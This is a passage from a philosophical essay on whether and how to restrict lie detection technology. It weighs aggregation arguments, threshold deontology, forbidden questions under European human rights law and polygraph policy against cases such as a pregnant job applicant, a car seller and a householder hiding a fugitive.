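Someone who thinks the job applicant has a claim against detection will object to the whole calculation, because it assumes that other people's gains can justify exposing her. The people who gain from catching frauds are not the people whose secrets come out, and she never agreed to be exposed for their protection. Most people reason this way about torture, and would reject torturing loan applicants without asking how many frauds it would solve.

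In general questioning, 760 of the 1,000 answers raise no flag, so they add nothing to the total. But if scanning a mind without permission is wrong in itself, as Wolpe believes, the operator has wronged the people who gave those answers as well as the malicious liars he caught. A consequentialist could count a small harm for every test, but that would still treat the wrong as something enough money could outweigh.

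The count also depends on a prior judgement about rights. An employer who thinks the pregnant applicant cheated him will count her lie as malicious and catching it as a benefit. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore get opposite results.

People who are willing to weigh harms still disagree about whether many small ones can add up to a large one. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares saving one person from death with saving many people from paralysis or from a mild headache. Many people think enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death, but no number of headaches would. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends this view with the principle that a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.

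If that principle is right, the 144 harmless lies in the first case might not count at all. Suppose they are all compliments, and one of the malicious lies is told by a man who plans to kill his wife. Embarrassment isn't nearly as serious as death, so the harm of exposing even a million compliments wouldn't outweigh her life. But the principle can also favour restriction, because catching any number of petty frauds wouldn't justify exposing one householder.

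*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) explains the philosopher Derek Parfit's reply. Suppose we always give one person an extra year of life rather than give everyone else an extra minute. If we repeat that choice often enough, everyone ends up worse off. In a population of a million, a million such choices would give each person one extra year, whereas the minutes would have added up to nearly two years each.

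This matters for lie detection because a policy repeats the same choice many times. The community members in DePaulo and colleagues' diary study told a kind lie about every four days, so general lie detection could embarrass each of them about ninety times a year. Those harms seem to add up, but Parfit's argument works best when everyone receives the large benefit at some point. Few people are ever about to be murdered, and a lifetime of compliments that no one checks for lies can't compensate a woman who is.

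Tomlin raises a further problem with counting only the serious claims, which is that real groups contain both serious and minor ones. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and we then add ten people facing mild impairment to each group. We would expect the additions to cancel out. But if a claim counts only when it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, the mild impairments count in the first group, where they are compared with severe impairment, but not in the second, where they are compared with death. Lie detection always involves mixed groups, with fugitives and flattered pianists on one side and murder victims and overcharged customers on the other. So the principle gives clear answers in simple cases but may not in the choice a legislature faces.

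### Thresholds and forbidden questions

Someone can believe that people have a claim against lie detection without thinking it absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a moderate position on which moral constraints hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. The simplest version sets one fixed threshold for every constraint. On a sliding scale, a more serious wrong needs a stronger justification. A sliding scale suits lie detection better, because using a voice analyser on a car seller's remarks about the brakes is much less intrusive than strapping a woman into a scanner and asking how she voted.

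Most human rights, including privacy, allow exceptions. Ienca and Andorno see an initial case for compulsory brain scans if a court issues a warrant and there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime. They are less sure once they consider the right not to incriminate oneself.

Any threshold looks somewhat arbitrary and can create strange incentives. Suppose officials could scan people only when ten lives were at stake. If nine were, they could endanger a tenth person to reach the threshold, then use the scan to help save all ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about killing an innocent person. Legislators often draw arbitrary lines, as with drink-driving limits, so arbitrariness is a weaker objection to a law than to a moral theory. The larger risk is that the officials who want to use the machine will also estimate how many lives are at stake.

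A list of forbidden questions avoids that risk, and European human rights law already contains something like one. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* that the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to intrude on private life if it has a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim, and a method that is necessary and proportionate. But the Convention's protection of a person's inner convictions is absolute, so no aim would justify a scan to discover someone's politics or religion. It isn't clear whether a test for lying about an alibi would reveal a "thought" in the protected sense.

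A legislature could follow this pattern by forbidding lie detection on certain subjects, such as votes, faith and pregnancy, and requiring a proportionate reason for all others. The forbidden subjects would need careful wording. A ban covering "sexual history" would protect a gay man who hides his sexuality from his neighbours, but also a man who tells a new partner that he has no infections when he knows he does.

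### Which lies each restriction protects

Every restriction protects some malicious lies along with the harmless ones. The main options differ in how many of each they cover.

| Restriction | Harmless lies it protects | Malicious lies it also protects |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Nearly all, wherever people obey the law | All those that only a detector would catch |
| Only in certain settings | Those told at home and among friends | The unfaithful husband's, and a violent partner's |
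| Only by or on certain people | Those told to or by everyone else | Frauds outside the permitted group |
| Only on certain questions | Those on forbidden subjects | The few malicious lies on those subjects |
| Limits on using the results | None from exposure, but some from punishment | Those that nobody can prove by other means |

A total ban on lie detection protects the friend, the applicant and the car seller, but it also stops innocent suspects and honest sellers from proving that they are sincere. The case for a total ban is strongest if narrower limits won't hold. A commenter on *Don't build mindreading* compares mind reading with smart cameras that a company sells to schools to prevent shootings, and expects that once the cameras are installed, schools will use them to control pupils in other ways.

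Limiting lie detection to certain settings, such as the zones in Sam Harris's Edge essay, protects compliments but not an applicant who tells a bank a harmless lie. A bank could do better by testing only applicants whose papers look suspicious. Suppose 150 applications look suspicious, and they contain 80 of the malicious lies, 5 of the harmless ones and 65 true answers. The detector would catch 64 frauds, compared with 80 if the bank tested everyone, but the number of harmless liars exposed and truthful applicants wrongly flagged would fall from 104 to about 10.

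Testing fewer people achieves less if they aren't chosen on suspicion. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A cut like this greatly reduces the total number of false accusations. But a truthful person who still has to take the test is no less likely to get a false result, as the National Research Council points out about a similar proposal for the FBI.

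Limits on how people use lie detection results mostly help truthful people. The Department of Energy had a rule against punishing an employee solely because of a polygraph result, and the National Research Council thought agencies should treat a bad result only as a reason to investigate further. An investigation can clear someone who told the truth, but if an applicant lied about being pregnant, it will confirm the pregnancy. These limits can also fail in practice. At one point the CIA had several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results. Their careers stopped, in some cases for years, although nobody had shown that they had done anything wrong.

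Limits on questions protect the fewest malicious lies for each harmless lie they save, provided that the list of banned questions is short. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 women whether they are pregnant, and the 50 who are pregnant deny it. The same detector would expose 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the others. It would catch no malicious lies, so no value of G could justify using it. But examiners may collect more than they ask for. Ligthart and colleagues note that an electrode test for one brain wave reveals little beyond whether a person recognises a picture, whereas a functional MRI scan records activity across the whole brain, which someone could later reanalyse for other purposes. A ban on certain questions therefore also needs a rule about deleting data.

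### When a restriction is justified

The case for restricting lie detection gets stronger as more of these conditions hold:

- The person asking has no standing to demand the truth on this subject.
- Refusing to answer is costly, because it reveals the secret or loses the person something she needs.
- The person asking has power to punish her for the answer.
- A large share of the lies that people tell in reply are harmless.
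- No milder remedy, such as letting people decline the test, would protect them.

The first condition matters most to people who believe in a claim against detection, and the fourth matters most to those who rely on the count. Both groups have reason to care about the second and third, because these raise the harm of each exposure.

None of the conditions clearly holds for the car seller. The buyer is asking about brakes that her life will depend on. If he refuses the test, he loses one sale, and the worst she can do to him is walk away or report a fraud. Nearly all sellers who lie about brakes do so maliciously. She might do better to pay a mechanic, who could also find a fault the seller didn't know about, but protecting harmless lies is no reason to stop her from testing the seller.

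All five conditions hold for the applicant, at least if we accept that her pregnancy is not the employer's business. Letting her decline the test wouldn't help, because of unravelling. A ban on testing anyone about pregnancy would barely weaken the employer's protection against fraud, since he could still test her on her qualifications. She owes him the truth about those, much as a witness owes it to a court. Ligthart and colleagues argue that checking whether a witness is telling the truth hardly restricts the witness's autonomy any further than the duty itself does.

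The conditions hold most strongly for the householder. The armed men have no right to ask, silence would give the fugitive away, and they will kill people because of the answer. Every lie that people tell them to hide someone is harmless in the relevant sense. But only restrictions on developing, selling or exporting the machines could help the householder, and those would also keep the machines from courts and banks that would use them well. Whether the restrictions are worth it depends on how likely such men are to get a detector despite them, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

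In the case of the friend at the concert, some conditions favor a restriction and others don't. Nearly all lies of this kind are harmless, and "I'd rather not say" would hurt the pianist about as much as criticism. But she has every right to ask about her own playing, and she has little power over him beyond being cross. She also bears much of the harm if she checks his answer and doesn't like the result. A law against testing one's friends would be hard to enforce and would take that choice away from her. Good manners could prevent most of this testing, as they already keep most people from reading a friend's letters. The case for a restriction would be stronger if a device tested every remark in a room without being asked, because that would turn her occasional choice into the general questioning of the first case.
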